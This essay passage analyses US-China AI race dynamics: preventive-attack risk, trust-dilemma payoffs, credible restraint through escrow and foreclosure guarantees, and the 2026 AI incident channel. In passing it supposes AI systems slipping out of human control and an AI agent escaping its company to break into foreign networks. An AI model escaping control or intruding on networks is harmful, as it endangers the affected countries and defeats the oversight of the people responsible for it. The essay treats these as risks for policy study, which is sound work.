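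Some critics prefer a strategy that does not depend on threats. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay on MAIM, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise want the United States to focus on avoiding disaster whatever course AI takes. They would have it make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter new weapons. Resilience gives a country less reason to attack a rival, because it expects to survive the rival's progress.

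### How likely is a preventive attack?

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, sets out the conditions that push governments towards preventive war and applies them to AGI. Views differ on how likely such a war is, and Patell and Guest place Burdette's work at the low end and that of Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end.

Rendall and colleagues, who cite the same working paper, find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. They add that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They do not rule out war, though. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and a government might take a similar risk if it had clear evidence that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself.

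The risk may therefore be low partly because leaders do not believe the forecasts. The newsletter Import AI draws this lesson from RAND's work on the subject. It warns that advisers who persuade governments that AI will soon be extremely powerful might make them more careful about safety, but could also make them more willing to attack.

### The case that racing defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman turn this into an argument against racing. They accept, for the sake of argument, the two assumptions behind the American case for a race: that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive.

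If both are true, China will see an American project as a threat to its existence. Better security would protect the American lead by stopping China from stealing the model, but it would also give China more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might avoid an attack. China might not realise what is at stake, but then there would be no race to win. The Americans might hide the project, but its enormous data centres would make that difficult. Or China might hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be too close to leave the Americans time for safety.

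They think the same assumptions make two other dangers worse. To overpower every other country's armed forces, AI would have to improve extremely quickly, which would leave little time to learn how to control it. And the few people who controlled such a system could use it against their own country's voters, courts and legislature.

They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would prefer that neither raced but would race if it expected the other to. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does. In their example, each country scores 10 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. With these scores, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11 per cent chance that its rival will do the same. Inspection that was far from perfect could then be enough,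 whereas the American planners of 1946 had wanted a guarantee.

The answer depends heavily on the value of racing alone. If that were worth 9 instead of 2, a country would need to be more than 50 per cent confident in its rival. If it were worth more than 10, no amount of confidence would be enough, and the countries would be in a prisoner's dilemma.

Another of their examples is less encouraging. Suppose the United States is 90 per cent sure it can control superintelligence, and thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If American leaders consider a Chinese success as bad as losing control, building carries a 10 per cent risk of disaster and holding back a 20 per cent risk, so they build. They would hold back only if they were more than 90 per cent confident that China would too. But this calculation leaves out the dangers of war and dictatorship.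 If those raised the total risk of building to 60 per cent, American leaders would need only a little more than 40 per cent confidence that China would hold back.

Much therefore depends on whether leaders believe in these dangers, and an official who trusts the country's missile defences and safety researchers may not. Root (2026) finds in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that shared risks, such as AI that nobody controls, could create conditions for cooperation. According to Rendall and colleagues, China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, which makes trust somewhat easier.

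Verification would still have to prove that a country was complying without revealing its military secrets. The Soviets thought the Baruch Plan would reveal too much, since it included surveys of their uranium deposits. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be easier to detect, since satellites can see very large data centres. Detection would become harder if companies learned to train such systems across many smaller sites.

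### Why a promise of restraint is hard to believe

If the United States pulled ahead anyway, it would have good reason to convince its rivals that it did not intend to destroy them, because they might otherwise attack first. Patell and Guest examine how it could do this and find two main obstacles.

Rivals might doubt a leader's promises for two reasons. First, a country may have less to lose by breaking a promise as it becomes more powerful. The United States now cares about losing money, trade or its good reputation, but a country with superintelligence might not. Second, intentions change. Voters may choose a different president, or the same president may become more ambitious once domination is possible. Even if Stalin had known how much Truman hated the bomb, he could not have relied on that in the autumn of 1948, when Truman seemed likely to lose office.

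American officials also hid much of the restraint they felt, partly because they feared that showing it would invite a Soviet attack. A government that deters its enemy by seeming ready to use a weapon will struggle to convince that enemy that it is reluctant to do so.

A government can make a promise believable through costly signals, which are actions that would not be worthwhile for a government planning to break its word. Spending money in advance does not work here, because an aggressive government would gladly spend the same amount to keep its rivals calm until it could crush them. In Patell and Guest's simplest model, a promise reassures the rival only if an aggressive government would lose at least as much by breaking it as it would gain from domination. Even an aggressive government would then keep the promise, so the rival would not need to know which kind of government it faced.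 Breaking a public pledge is unlikely to bring so large a loss. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, and other countries could do little to a United States that dominated them.

Patell and Guest think an escrow might do better. The United States could keep many AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. If it attacked anyone, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. This resembles Acheson and Lilienthal's idea of spreading atomic plants among many countries. But the chips might be worth far less to the United States than domination, and it might be able to take them back by force.

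The other approach, called a foreclosure guarantee, is to remove the option of attacking. Developers could build AI systems that lacked the abilities needed for an attack, or that refused to help with one even when their own government ordered it. Engineers could design weapons that fired only after an enemy had attacked, or missiles that shut down when they entered a rival's airspace. A rival that was sure of the guarantee would no longer have to worry about American intentions.

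It would be very hard to reassure a rival. The rival would need to check every powerful AI system it knew about and make sure there were no secret ones. A system that refused to design weapons might still make discoveries that people could turn into weapons, or help build a successor without the same limits. Developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse reliably, even when they want to.

Changes to American law would offer less protection but need no new technology. Presidents normally have to notify Congress before a covert operation begins, but in extraordinary circumstances they can delay the notice or limit it to eight congressional leaders. Congress could narrow these exceptions, but it would have to word any new law carefully. A 2014 bill would have required the president to consult Congress about combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or that the president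 expected to last, more than a week. A sudden attack by AI might not meet either condition.

Some of these steps could backfire. If the United States publicly limited its use of AI-designed weapons, rivals might conclude that it was about to have some.

### Why uncertainty helps

Patell and Guest are more hopeful about a rival that is unsure what will happen. It may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that the United States would use it to destroy the rival. The chance of the worst outcome is the product of the three probabilities, so each doubt makes an attack less attractive.

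The figures in the table are invented. Suppose an attack on American data centres has a 20 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war and, if there is no war, a 50 per cent chance of ending the danger. Suppose too that the rival considers nuclear war as bad as being destroyed by the United States.

| Chance that a decisive advantage is possible | Chance that the United States gets it | Chance that it would use it to destroy the rival | Risk of disaster if the rival waits | Risk if the rival attacks | Safer choice |
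|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 80% | 80% | 52% | Attack |
| 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% | 40% | Attack |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 51% | 40% | Attack |
| 80% | 80% | 50% | 32% | 33% | Wait |
| 50% | 50% | 100% | 25% | 30% | Wait |

If the rival is certain that the United States will get a decisive advantage, lowering its estimate of the chance of American aggression from 80 to 50 per cent does not prevent an attack. If it is only fairly confident, the same reassurance is just enough to prevent one. In the last row, the rival does not attack even without reassurance.

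Patell and Guest add that a promise may not have to last forever, because a rival that expects to catch up within a few years needs to feel safe only until then. Uncertainty about the size of the American lead could make an attack more likely if the rival overestimated it, but it also gives diplomats room to negotiate.

### Offering control while ahead

The United States offered international control of atomic energy while it was the only country with the bomb. A leader has something valuable to give up, so its rivals have reason to consider its offer. But a leader also tends to ask the weaker side to take the first risk, as the Americans did in 1946, when Stalin was already building his own bomb.

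An AI leader might do better to make its offer before anyone knows who will win. Each country would then have a reason to insure itself against losing, and none would have to surrender a finished weapon. Hendrycks and colleagues mention one such arrangement, an international consortium to lead AI development, and compare it to the Baruch Plan. They say policymakers have shown less interest in it than in an American project to get ahead.

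The United States and China have begun with much smaller steps: after their summit in Washington in late September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Trump wanted to call the subject "super intelligence" and claimed that Xi liked the term. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, the Chinese foreign ministry said it respected the American wording but did not confirm Trump's claim.

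According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the announcement gave no starting date for the channel and did not define which incidents the two governments would report or what information they would share. The analyst Paul Triolo, in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, expects one trigger to be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report such incidents.

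If an AI agent escaped from an American company and broke into a Chinese network, China might mistake the break-in for deliberate sabotage. A quick explanation from Washington through the channel could prevent that dangerous mistake, but only if China believed it, and a government that had ordered sabotage would also have reason to call it an accident.

Neither the United States nor China has agreed to limit any lead in AI. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, told a panel, VOA reported, that the summit's modest results may be close to the most that present relations allow. He thinks the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. The narrow gap could also be a reason to talk now, since neither country can yet be sure of winning.

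Both governments had said the next talks would take place in November. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that by 11 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was saying that the dialogue had been established and the incident channel was still being set up. He expected the two countries to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping people in command of them.
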